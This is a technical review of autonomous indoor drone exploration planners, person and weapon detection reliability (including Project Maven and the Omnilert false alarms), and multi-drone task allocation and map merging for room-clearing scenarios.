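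Sampling limits the work because the planner scores a set number of candidates, however many frontier cells there are, but each score can still take a long time to compute. In a simulated apartment mapped at 10 centimetres, Selin and colleagues found that an earlier next-best-view planner took about 10 seconds per decision to estimate gain and another 5 to check for collisions, while the drone hovered. Halving the voxel width makes that planner's gain estimate take 16 times as long. Using fewer rays to estimate gain cut the 10 seconds to 0.04.

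### FUEL and the planners that followed

Frontier-based exploration can work in three dimensions if the software handles frontiers efficiently. *FUEL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a planner that many later papers use as a baseline. The planner updates frontiers only where the map has changed, splits large ones into smaller clusters and samples viewpoints around each cluster. It then looks for the quickest tour of all the clusters, a version of the travelling salesman problem. Next, it adjusts the nearest viewpoints on the tour and computes a smooth path to the first one. It plans again as soon as the map changes.

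FUEL estimates the time between two viewpoints as the longer of the flying time and the turning time. At 2 metres per second, a viewpoint 3 metres away takes 1.5 seconds to reach. If the drone also has to turn halfway round at 0.9 radians per second, the move takes 3.5 seconds. A viewpoint close behind the drone can therefore take longer to reach than one further ahead.

Zhou and colleagues compared FUEL with three other planners in simulation, with three runs each and a speed limit of 2 metres per second. FUEL took 104 seconds on average to explore a space of 10 × 20 × 5 metres containing a bridge. Yamauchi's nearest-frontier method took 575 seconds, a frontier method designed to keep the drone moving fast took 288, and a next-best-view planner took 857. In a maze of 20 × 80 × 3 metres, FUEL took 168 seconds, the nearest-frontier method 814, the fast-moving frontier method 669, and the next-best-view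 planner 1,037. The team also flew a real drone through two cluttered rooms using only its onboard position estimate.

The simulations gave every drone its exact position, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. FUEL's tour also doesn't include the flight back to the entrance, so a drone that has to return needs enough battery to fly longer than these times.

In *SCOPE*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a newer comparison in five simulated sites, again limiting speed to 2 metres per second along each axis. The table gives average times in seconds over ten runs. FAEP, RACER and FALCON are planners published after FUEL.

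| Site | FUEL | FAEP | RACER | FALCON | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex office | 277 | 209 | 252 | 172 | 158 |
| Smaller office | 150 | 142 | 124 | 98 | 102 |
| Two-storey office with stairs | 237 | 220 | 243 | 177 | 184 |
| Maze | 346 | 331 | Failed | 234 | 229 |
| Tunnel | 63 | 60 | 61 | 50 | 47 |

FALCON and SCOPE are close in speed, and FUEL is now well behind both. SCOPE's larger advantage is that it needs less computing time. In the complex office it took 7.7 milliseconds per planning step, against 148 for FALCON, because it plans a new route order for the whole site only when it runs out of nearby targets. On a small drone, that leaves more computing power for other jobs, such as recognising people.

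Li and colleagues limited their real drone to 0.5 metres per second along each axis. It explored a laboratory in 96 seconds and a cluttered 13 × 12 metre office in 79 seconds. SCOPE's path through the simulated complex office was 298 metres long. At 0.5 metres per second, that path would take about ten minutes, so a drone with a seven-minute battery, such as Elbit's Lanius, would not finish it.

*RAVEN* (2026), another benchmark, scores planners on position error as well as time in a simulated corridor, warehouse, office and apartment. It also counts loop closures, in which the drone recognizes a place it has already visited. A planner built only for speed may skip these.

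*Explore From Sketch* (2026) describes a planner that uses a rough map loaded in advance. It explored a simulated garage in 601 seconds with an accurate map, 609 with a distorted one and 625 with a partial one. EPIC, a recent planner, took 709 seconds without a map. FUEL took 1,626, partly because it flew at a little over half EPIC's speed. Even a poor floor plan seems worth loading, although the saving over EPIC is only 12 to 15 per cent.

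### Exploring by what the drone recognises

All the planners above treat every cubic metre of unknown space as equally valuable. Semantic-aware exploration adds value near things that the drone's software recognises, such as doorways or furniture. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Autonomous Exploration for UAVs in Unknown Indoor Environments*, score each viewpoint as follows:

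Score = (G + R) / T

G is the geometric gain, a weighted count of visible voxels, and T is the estimated travel time. R is the semantic reward, to which each recognised object adds w × (1 − d/r), where w is the object's importance, d is its distance from the viewpoint and r is the radius within which it counts. An object with w = 100 and r = 4 metres adds 75 points to a viewpoint 1 metre away, 25 at 3 metres and nothing beyond 4. The choice of w matters as much as that of λ in the earlier formula. If w is small compared with the voxel counts, the object makes no difference to the drone's choice, and if w is very large, the drone may neglect the rest of the building.

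Nguyen and colleagues' planner extends an earlier one (DEP). They tested it in three simulated apartments against DEP, a basic next-best-view planner (NBV) and Selin and colleagues' planner (AEP). The table gives each planner's flight time and the share of the apartment it mapped.

| Apartment | NBV | AEP | DEP | Semantic planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m² | 116 s, 83% | 135 s, 83% | 92 s, 84% | 81 s, 91% |
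| 100 m² | 151 s, 81% | 195 s, 92% | 183 s, 94% | 129 s, 94% |
| 200 m² | 209 s, 51% | 443 s, 80% | 352 s, 83% | 293 s, 90% |

NBV had the shortest time in the largest apartment only because it stopped with half the space unmapped. The semantic planner's good results may somewhat overstate its performance, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the number of sampled viewpoints separately for each apartment after trying several values there. In the smallest apartment, coverage fell to 72 per cent with 45 samples instead of 30. DEP's time in the largest apartment also matches the time of one of the semantic planner's trial runs to a hundredth of a second, which may be a copying error.

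A drone can also search for one particular thing. *STEM* (Sethi, Lodel and colleagues, 2026) extends FUEL so that the drone first visits frontiers near objects related to its target. Before the flight, a language model rates how closely each type of object is related to a phrase such as "human in earthquake". During the flight, the software spreads these ratings from the objects the drone detects to nearby frontiers. Sethi and colleagues report that, in two simulated environments, their planner found targets faster and more often than planners that only explore. They also flew it on a real drone.

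*Semantic-Aware Guided Drone Exploration for Language-Conditioned 3D Indoor Mapping* (2026) presents a similar system that adds semantic guidance without changing the geometric planner, so any difference in how the drone finds objects must come from the guidance.

These ratings are a reasonable guide to where an earthquake victim might be, but they are less reliable for someone who is hiding from the drone and may choose an unlikely place on purpose. Sethi and colleagues keep ordinary exploration in their planner in case the ratings are wrong, so the drone should still reach unlikely places later.

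### Closed doors, stairs, dead ends and moving people

**Closed doors.** In a voxel map, a closed door is a solid surface, like a wall. It has no frontier, so the planner has no reason to send the drone there. Selin and colleagues define exploration as complete when the drone has observed every point its sensors can observe, which leaves out sealed spaces. A drone could fly down a corridor of ten closed offices and finish without seeing inside any of them. Nova 2 detects what Shield AI calls "portals", which could let it mark closed doors for soldiers to check, though the company doesn't say whether it does. *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* describes a robot that moves objects to see behind them, but a small scout drone generally can't open a door.

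A planner can mistake glass for open space. González-Baños and Latombe's robot could not detect a glass door at Stanford because its laser passed through the glass. The planner scored the door as the entrance to a large unexplored area, and the operator had to override the planner.

**Stairs.** A planner with a 3D map handles a stairwell like any other opening, and all five planners in Li and colleagues' test explored the two-storey office. But the researchers had limited each planner to a box slightly larger than the site, and nobody knows the right box for an unfamiliar building. If the box is too low, the drone won't explore the upper floor, and if it is too large, the drone may follow a frontier out of a window. Li and colleagues suspect that sensitivity to the box contributed to RACER's failure in the maze.

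A drone that leaves a small side room for later may have to fly back across the building to explore it. SCOPE gives priority to isolated unexplored pockets while the drone is still nearby. In the maze, switching off this priority lengthened the average run from 229 seconds to 236. Replacing the overall tour with a rule of going to the nearest target lengthened it to 269.

Most of these planners assume that nothing in the building changes. Once Selin and colleagues' software finds that a viewpoint has no gain left, it never recalculates that value, so the drone has no reason to go back if a person walks from an unexplored room into an explored one. González-Baños and Latombe combine scans by marking a space as empty if any scan showed it empty, which removes people and other moving objects from the map. They consider this an advantage, which it is when the goal is to make a floor plan.

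### Why a mapped room may not be clear

Coverage is the share of a space that the drone has mapped. When soldiers call a room clear, they mean that nobody left in it could threaten them. A drone can achieve high coverage and still miss a person.

A drone may map a room with one sensor and look for people with another. A lidar can map a whole room from the doorway while the camera points at one corner. The search robot in *Fast LiDAR Informed Visual Search in Unseen Indoor Environments* (2023) therefore keeps one map of what its lidar has covered and another of what its camera has searched. Its planner also favours viewpoints from which the camera can inspect lidar points that don't match the known map.

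A person can also be in view without counting as found, because Sethi and colleagues require a target to fill more than a set share of the image. Someone at the far end of a hall, or with only a foot showing from behind a desk, might fall below that threshold even though the drone has mapped the space around them.

Planners also deliberately ignore small gaps. FUEL discards small frontier clusters because they usually come from sensor noise, and González-Baños and Latombe's robot stops when the remaining gaps at the edge of its map are short enough. An adult could easily hide behind a sofa in a space 2 metres long, 0.8 high and 0.5 deep, but Selin and colleagues' planner might never look there. The space's volume is 0.8 m³, which is below their threshold of 2 even before any reduction for distance.

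The coverage figure doesn't show where the gaps are. In the real office, Li and colleagues' drone mapped 323.5 m³ of a 390 m³ space. The other 17 per cent includes the insides of furniture, which no drone could map, but it may also include places where a person could be.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the probability, before the search, that someone is in the room. Let c be the probability that the camera gets a good view of the place where that person is, and d the probability that the software then recognises them. If there are no false alarms, the probability that someone is there after the drone has found nobody is:

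P = q(1 − cd) / (q(1 − cd) + 1 − q)

This example uses q = 0.3 and d = 0.9. If people are equally likely to be anywhere in the room and the camera has covered 95 per cent of it, c is 0.95 and P is about 6 per cent. If people hide and the camera has seen only half of the hiding places, c is 0.5 and P rises to 19 per cent, even though the drone could report the same coverage. P applies only to the moment of the search, since someone may enter the room after the drone has left.

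## How people and threats are recognised, and how often that goes wrong

That calculation assumed the software recognises nine in ten of the people its camera sees well. The real share depends on the light, the air and the software's settings, and can fall to almost zero. It also measures only whether the software detects a person, while soldiers about to enter a building want to know whether that person is armed and whether they are allowed to shoot.

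### What a detector puts out

A detector is usually a neural network trained on thousands of labelled pictures. For each object it finds in an image, it returns a box around the object, a class such as "person" or "rifle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software can then combine the box with the drone's depth measurements and position to mark the object on the map.

An engineer sets a threshold, and the software drops every entry that scores below it. With a low threshold, it finds more people but also reports more coats on chairs. Two measures describe the result:

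```
precision = correct detections / all detections
recall    = correct detections / all people present
```

*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) measured the recall and precision of three detectors on pictures from search-and-rescue drones. It counted a detection as correct if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered. One set of pictures contained 1,097 people. One detector, Faster R-CNN, found about 964 of them and raised 33 false alarms, so its recall was 88 per cent and its precision 97 per cent. When strong synthetic glare was added to the same pictures, it found about 690 people and raised 655 false alarms, which lowered its recall to 63 per cent and its precision to 51 per cent.

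For each detector, Vinaykumar and Kamasani picked the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on clear pictures. It was 0.96 for Faster R-CNN and 0.30 for YOLOv11. A score of 0.9 would therefore be too low to report with Faster R-CNN but far above the threshold for YOLOv11, so a score is not the probability that a person is there.

Their balance treats a missed person and a false alarm as equally bad, which soldiers might not. Missing someone is usually worse if they are about to walk into a room, but a false alarm can kill a bystander if they are about to fire into the room, so one threshold can't suit both uses.

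### Person, armed person, lawful target

Shield AI's *Nova 2*, a product page for the indoor drone, shows the label "Hostile, Bldg 55, Floor 76, Room 2". The text next to it mentions only detecting people and putting them on a map. Neither this text nor Shield AI's engineering account of the drone describes a way to recognise a weapon or an enemy.

Calling someone "hostile" combines three judgements: that a person is there, that the person is armed, and that soldiers may lawfully attack them. A camera can provide direct evidence for the first two, although a weapon is harder to see than the person carrying it, because it fills fewer pixels and the body often hides it. The way the software marks people on the display can also hide a weapon. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson describes how the US military had to choose between marking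 people with a box and marking them with a coloured blob early in Project Maven, its programme for finding objects in drone video and other imagery. The blob could cover whatever a person had on their shoulder.

Whether soldiers may attack depends on facts that a picture often doesn't show. A fighter who is surrendering, badly wounded or a prisoner is not a lawful target, and a civilian may keep a rifle at home. A man lying on the floor beside a gun could be wounded, asleep or waiting to shoot. A hostage and a captor may sit in the same room wearing similar clothes. To tell these people apart, someone has to know what happened before the drone arrived, or talk to them.

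Shield AI also promises on its page to cut "weeks of orbits" to "PID [positive identification] in minutes". Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, set a stricter standard in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). He said that telling a combatant from a non-combatant takes "layers" of information, and that analysts always look for corroboration.

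Software can correctly detect a vehicle without showing who is inside, so a correct detection can still lead to the wrong people being killed. This may have happened in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven's software picked out a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor says they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

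### Why half the alarms can be wrong

Suppose that a building holds 20 people, of whom 2 are armed. A classifier looks at each person and flags those it takes to be armed. It has a sensitivity of 95 per cent, meaning that it flags 95 per cent of armed people (another name for recall), and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes over 90 per cent of unarmed people. On average it gives:

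- 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 true alarms
- 18 × 0.10 = 1.8 false alarms

Only 1.9 of the 3.7 alarms, or 51 per cent, are right. The result depends on how many of the people are armed:

| Armed people among the 20 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 1.5 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0% |

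The same alarm should be trusted more in a bunker than in an apartment block, but the classifier has no information about which it is in. Raising the sensitivity hardly helps, because even at 100 per cent, only 53 per cent of the alarms would be right in a building with 2 armed people. For 90 per cent of the alarms there to be right, the specificity would have to rise to almost 99 per cent.

Published precision figures can hide this problem. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports a weapon detector with 94.3 per cent precision and 90.2 per cent recall, but 1,747 of its 2,191 test pictures showed a weapon. If each of those pictures showed exactly one weapon, the detector raised about 95 false alarms, or 4.3 for every 100 test pictures. At that rate, in 1,000 pictures of which only 10 show a weapon, the detector would find 9 weapons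 and raise more than 40 false alarms, so its precision would be about 17 per cent.

Schools in Baltimore County, in the United States, connected gun-detection software from the company Omnilert to more than 7,000 cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports a state inspector general's findings that the company's monitoring system filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the schools required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than 4 police calls. Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were plain errors.

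In one false alarm, Omnilert's software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun outside Kenwood High School. According to a lawsuit, it gave a 90 per cent probability that a teenager was holding a gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) shows that safety staff cancelled the alert within two minutes. The principal still reported it to the school's police officer 11 minutes later, and the students say that officers arrived with guns drawn. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that its software failed to detect the handgun in a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025, but no court has ruled on the claim.

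### Why more video of the same scene helps little

One remedy is to wait for a second frame. If the errors in the two frames were independent, an unarmed person would trigger a false alarm in both only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In the building with 2 armed people, there would then be 0.18 false alarms and 1.8 true ones, so 91 per cent of the alarms would be right.

However, errors in successive frames are not independent. The inspector general attributed the Kenwood alert to the student's hand movements, the position of the bag and the way it reflected light. The next frame, a thirtieth of a second later, would have shown nearly the same thing. Suppose 80 per cent of the false alarms have lasting causes like these. Waiting for more frames then cannot bring the average below 1.4 false alarms (1.8 × 0.8), and at most 57 per cent of the alarms will be right.

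Extra frames help against random errors. Maven's first algorithms judged every frame separately, so their markers flickered on and off. Manson told Hendrix that analysts found this so distracting that they soon stopped using the algorithms. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites work in which combining information over time made a detector more reliable in poor visibility. But when a mistake persists across frames, a steadier marker can make it look more convincing.

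A drone gets better evidence by moving, because what looks like a rifle barrel from one side of a room may turn out to be a broom handle when seen from the other. A thermal camera or a report from a neighbour can also help, because its errors usually have different causes.

### Darkness, smoke and snow

Vinaykumar and Kamasani kept each detector's threshold fixed while they degraded the pictures, because a crew in flight can't tune the software for every change in the weather. One set of pictures came from low-flying drones filming actors who played lost or injured people, and the other came from drones high above open country. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the most severe level of each condition.

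| Condition | Recall, low-flying drones | Recall, high-flying drones |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 88–89% | 75–79% |
| Rain | 78–86% | 0–6% |
| Glare | 63–67% | 61–68% |
| Partly under water | 46–50% | 33–47% |
| Motion blur | 33–48% | 0% |
| Smoke | 30–39% | 15–41% |
| Dust | 5–16% | 7–10% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light pictures kept 4.5 per cent of the original light, which Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare to a dim dusk. Lowering the detection threshold would not have helped much, because a measure of performance across all thresholds also fell almost to zero. Even with a third of the light left, the best detector found only 45 per cent of the people in the high-altitude pictures, and another found none.

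These conditions were synthetic, so the researchers also tried one detector on 300 real drone pictures taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of 759 people. The unfamiliar setting may explain some of this failure, since the pictures showed lit city streets and the detector had been trained on rescue scenes. Extra training on darkened pictures raised its recall in the worst synthetic darkness from 0 to 19 per cent, and the number of people it found in the real pictures from 2 to 4.

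Results also don't carry over well from one camera to another, so a detector that works in rain on one drone may fail on another. Most people were about the same size in pixels in both sets of pictures, but the blur that ruined the high-altitude set was 100 pixels long, compared with 16 in the other.

The operator sees the same view with no boxes whether a room is empty or the detector has missed the people in it. In the earlier example, a search that found nobody lowered the chance that the room held someone from 30 per cent to 6 per cent. With a recognition rate of 35 per cent, typical of the low-flying drones in smoke, the chance falls only to 22 per cent, and with a rate of zero it stays at 30. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest having the drone measure the light and alert the operator when the detector is unreliable, which would be cheap.

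Their percentages don't apply directly to a drone inside a building, where people are closer and fill more of the picture. Nova 2's infrared lamps and thermal camera should also make darkness much less of a problem, although Shield AI's page gives no detection rates. But an indoor drone's camera often captures people from near the ceiling or half hidden behind furniture, and a detector trained on ordinary photographs has had few examples of such views.

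Smoke indoors is also different from fog outdoors. *SmokeBench* (2025), a collection of matched clear and smoky pictures from the early stages of fires, was made because software designed to remove haze often fails on smoke. *A Task-Driven Evaluation* cites a comparison in which training a detector on bad-weather pictures generally worked better than cleaning up each picture first. For a drone that has to work in a breach, pictures of people in real smoke are probably the most useful training data.

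Snow can cause recognition systems to miss objects by changing how they look. In *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), every method missed the buses in a scene with snow and fog because the snow on the vehicles made them look too different from those in the training pictures.

### Project Maven's record

Project Maven, which started in 2017, provides the longest public record of military recognition software, although the numbers are patchy. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeated a report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy a week into its first combat trials. Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) is much less favourable about the early years. According to Kraus's review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected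 it. Even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

The best-known figures come from a Bloomberg report excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent for objects in general, so it isn't clear exactly what the test measured. Neither summary gives a false-alarm rate.

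*Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book, reports that long after Maven went into use in Ukraine, it still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed. At that rate, an area 10 kilometres square would produce 1,000 false detections for people to sort through. The review also reports that models' success rate dropped from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground.

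These numbers are too old to describe the current software, and officials have since said more about speed than accuracy. Whitworth told Defense One in 2025 that the time between an object's appearance and its detection had fallen by 80 per cent. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that Whitworth's agency now accredits models against formal criteria, with a standard record for each, and has approved one of Maven's. This improves the procedure, but it doesn't tell outsiders how often the model is wrong. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her they could limit the errors rather well, and she said this claim "needs to be continually tested".

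### Deliberate deception

An enemy can adapt to the detector by using camouflage and hiding places, which lower recall, or decoys, which lower precision. In the building with 2 armed people, two dummies as convincing as real gunmen would add another 1.9 false alarms on average and reduce the share of correct alarms from 51 to 34 per cent. Decoys also take up the time of whoever checks the alarms.

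Different things can fool people and software. During one raid in Somalia, Maven's software spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen. Yet the algorithms had trouble identifying Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, which a soldier would still recognise. An opponent who discovers such a weakness can exploit it until the developers retrain the model. Tests on pictures of people who weren't trying to deceive the software therefore probably overstate how well it will do in combat.

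The hardest deception to counter is a fighter posing as a civilian. A fighter can put down a rifle and walk out with the residents, and even a perfect weapon detector would find nothing. If soldiers then treat every unarmed adult as a possible fighter, they put the residents at risk.

### Machines and frightened soldiers

Supporters of recognition software argue that it could spare civilians because it doesn't panic, tire or seek revenge. A soldier in a doorway may have a second to decide whether a dark object is a gun, and hesitating can be fatal. A drone can hover and look again because only the drone is at risk. According to Kraus, a Maven team member who had witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot".

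In the best anecdote for this view, US forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into the frame. The analyst took 40 seconds to spot him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it found him in less than a second. That difference is large and useful, because 40 seconds could easily have been too long. But this is a single video, with no count of the false detections in the rest of the footage. The software also only had to find a person, while the analyst had to judge that he was a shepherd.

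The argument about fear is weak in one respect, because an operator who watches a drone's video from behind a wall isn't in the doorway either and also has time to look again. Much of the benefit therefore comes from sending a machine ahead, and soldiers can get that benefit without letting software decide who is hostile.

Sceptics add that better recognition may lead to more strikes. A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven told Manson, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Shabibi's investigation for the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept found no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven,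 and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52.

This doesn't show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that civilians in Somalia were visibly safer once Maven was in use.

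A fair test would show the same scenes to soldiers alone, software alone and soldiers using the software, with the soldiers under realistic stress and time pressure. Most of the people in the scenes would be unarmed, and some would be surrendering, wounded or captive. The testers would set the threshold beforehand, include smoke and darkness, have an opposing team try to deceive both the soldiers and the software, and count wrongful shots as well as missed threats. To find out whether any advantage holds in war, researchers would also need records of which strikes used the software, how many civilians each strike harmed and what rules applied at the time.

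## How many drones divide a task and stay in contact

A second drone can look at a suspicious object from the other side of the room. Several drones can also search a building faster than one, but only if they go to different rooms. To divide up the rooms, they have to exchange maps and plans by radio, and walls weaken the links between drones as well as the link to an operator.

### Central planning, auctions and local rules

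With central planning, one computer collects every drone's position and map and sends out assignments. It can compare every way of dividing the work. But Zhou, Xu and Shen point out in *RACER* (2022) that a drone may lose contact with that computer, and that the whole search stops if the computer fails.

In an auction, each drone computes what resources it would need for a task, and the lowest bidder gets the task. A standard method for robots is the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) applies to satellites. It alternates between two phases. First, each drone makes an ordered list of tasks, its bundle, without consulting the others, so the bundles often overlap. Then the drones exchange bids in pairs, and each task goes to the best bidder. Drones that lose a task look for another,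 and the phases repeat until nothing changes.

Under simple local rules, each drone follows the same instruction, such as flying to the nearest frontier. The drones don't negotiate, so any coordination comes from what each one senses nearby or reads from a shared map.

### An auction for four rooms

Suppose that four rooms open off a straight corridor, 4, 10, 19 and 26 metres from the entrance. Drone 1 is at the entrance, drone 2 is 12 metres in, and drone 3 is 30 metres in, at the far end. These are their travel costs in metres:

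| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Room D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 26 |
| Drone 2 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 14 |
| Drone 3 | 26 | 20 | 11 | 4 |

Each drone may bid for up to two rooms, and its bid is the distance a room adds to its route. Drone 1 bids 4 for A. Room B is 6 metres beyond A, so drone 1 bids 6 for it instead of 10. Drone 2 bids 2 for B and another 6 for A. Drone 3 bids 4 for D and another 7 for C.

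When the drones compare bids, drone 1 keeps A (4 against 6), drone 2 keeps B (2 against 6), and drone 3 keeps C and D. Drones 1 and 2 now have room for a second task, but neither can beat drone 3's bids. C would add 9 metres to drone 2's route and 15 to drone 1's. The auction ends with the drones flying 17 metres in total, and drone 3 has the longest route, at 11 metres.

If drone 1 had lost A, its bid of 6 for B would have been wrong, because B is 10 metres from the entrance. So when a drone loses a task, CBBA makes it drop every task it added to its list after that one.

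No other division of these rooms needs less than 17 metres in total. But soldiers may care more about how soon the last room is done. A central planner with that goal would give A and B to drone 1, C to drone 2 and D to drone 3, which cuts the longest route to 10 metres and raises the total to 21.

Without radio, drones that always go to the nearest room they haven't visited would start with A, B and D. Drone 1 would then leave A for B while drone 2 left B for A, and they would meet head-on in the corridor.

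### The same auction with a lost message

Now suppose drone 2's bid for B reaches drone 3 but not drone 1, and the drones set off before any drone repeats it. Drone 1 has no record of a better bid than its own, so it searches A and then B, and drone 2 searches B too. The lost message adds 6 metres of flying, but the drones still search every room.

A different lost message can leave a room unsearched. Suppose drone 3 wins C and D, finds its battery is too low for both, and announces that it is giving up C. If drone 2 receives the announcement, it takes C, which adds 9 metres to its route. If neither of the others receives it, both still list C as drone 3's room and no drone searches it. C stays blank on the merged map, and the team can correct the mistake only if the drones regain contact with enough battery left.

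In *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested how well such methods cope with poor communication, using four simulated robots and ten targets whose positions the robots knew. In one test, the robots had to agree on a complete division of the targets before they moved. A version of CBBA reached a stable agreement in 98 of 100 trials with perfect communication, but in 9 of 100 when each message had a 50 per cent chance of being lost.

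Two other methods succeeded in all 100 trials. In one, each robot solves the whole assignment problem for itself from the same list of positions, so they all get the same answer without sending bids. But Lott and Honary gave every robot that list at the start, so lost messages could not affect the result. Drones in an unknown building would first have to tell each other about each new room.

Failed agreements mattered less once the robots were moving, because the robots kept reassigning targets on the way. The longest route averaged 26.9 grid steps with the CBBA version and 24.5 with the best method across 24 kinds of poor communication. Even with the best method, robots made about 1.4 repeat visits per mission.

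Short bundles took much less computing time in the same experiments. With 50 targets and perfect communication, robots running the CBBA version needed 310 seconds of computing to agree on a complete division in advance. When each robot planned only two targets ahead, the whole team used 0.26 seconds over an entire mission. Planning much further ahead is of little use to drones in a building, since the list of rooms keeps changing as they explore.

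### Negotiating in pairs

RACER divides the unexplored space into blocks and reallocates them between two drones at a time. When two drones come into contact, they pool their blocks and split them again so that both routes are short and both drones have a similar volume left to explore. Zhou and colleagues used four drones in a simulated office to compare this method with others. The table gives average exploration times in seconds. It has no times for the central planner with limited radio range because that planner needs constant contact.

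| Method | Unlimited range | 10 metres | 5 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central planner | 45.0 | – | – |
| Auction | 50.6 | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Pairs dividing frontiers | 47.7 | 51.6 | 55.9 |
| RACER | 35.8 | 40.2 | 47.3 |

This doesn't show that negotiating in pairs is better than central planning, because the two methods divided different things. The central planner divided up frontiers, and a small frontier may have a large hall behind it, while RACER divided up the space itself. When both methods divided the same targets in a separate test, pairwise negotiation produced routes 1 to 3 per cent longer than the central planner's, a small drawback for a method that needs no central computer.

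Zhou and colleagues also flew real quadrotors that explored together with all their software running on board, which they believed was a first. Later work on exploration by teams of drones cites another swarm paper from 2022, *Swarm of Micro Flying Robots in the Wild*, published in *Science Robotics*.

### Why every drone can't talk to every other

A team of n drones has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Three drones have 3 pairs, 10 have 45 and 100 have 4,950, so increasing a team from 10 drones to 100 multiplies the number of pairs by 110.

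If each drone sends 20 kilobytes a second separately to every other drone, ten drones produce 10 × 9 × 20 kB, or 1.8 megabytes a second, and 100 drones produce 198 megabytes a second. RACER's wireless network could carry more than 3 megabytes a second, which is enough for ten drones but probably far too little for 100. If each drone instead broadcasts its message once to all the others, the totals fall to 0.2 and 2 megabytes a second. But this works only if all the drones are in range of each other. Inside a building, other drones have to pass the message on, and each repeat uses the radio channel again.

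*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) identifies this traffic as a core limitation of CBBA in large teams. One remedy is to send a message only when something has changed. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025), Sao, Ho and colleagues cut the number of messages by up to 52 per cent this way without making the assignments worse. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of pairs of drones, however, a 52 per cent cut lets the team grow by only about 44 per cent before traffic returns to its original level.

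Splitting the team into local groups helps more. A hundred drones in ten groups of ten have 450 pairs within the groups. If one drone in each group also links to its counterparts in the other groups, that adds 45 pairs, making 495 instead of 4,950. If a group's linking drone crashes, the group loses contact with the rest of the team until another drone takes over.

### Merging maps

Before two drones can merge their maps, they have to work out where they are relative to each other. RACER's drones do this by recognising places that both have seen, so they start the mission in an area where they can see the same features. If they get their relative positions wrong, the same wall can appear twice on the merged map.

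The software then combines the drones' estimates for each voxel. Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026), in *IMAGINE*, do this by adding log-odds:

```
L = ln(p / (1 − p))
L_merged = L₁ + L₂
```

Here p is the voxel's occupancy probability. If both drones put it at 0.7, each has L = 0.85, and the sum is 1.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. If one drone has 0.7 and the other 0.3, their L values cancel and the combined probability is 0.5.

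Adding the drones' estimates is correct only if their evidence is independent. If drone 2's estimate came from drone 1's scan, the merged map counts one measurement twice and overstates the certainty. RACER should prevent this because each drone broadcasts a list of the map pieces it holds, and its neighbours send only the missing ones. This also recovers pieces lost in transmission and lets a drone pass on maps from teammates that are out of range.

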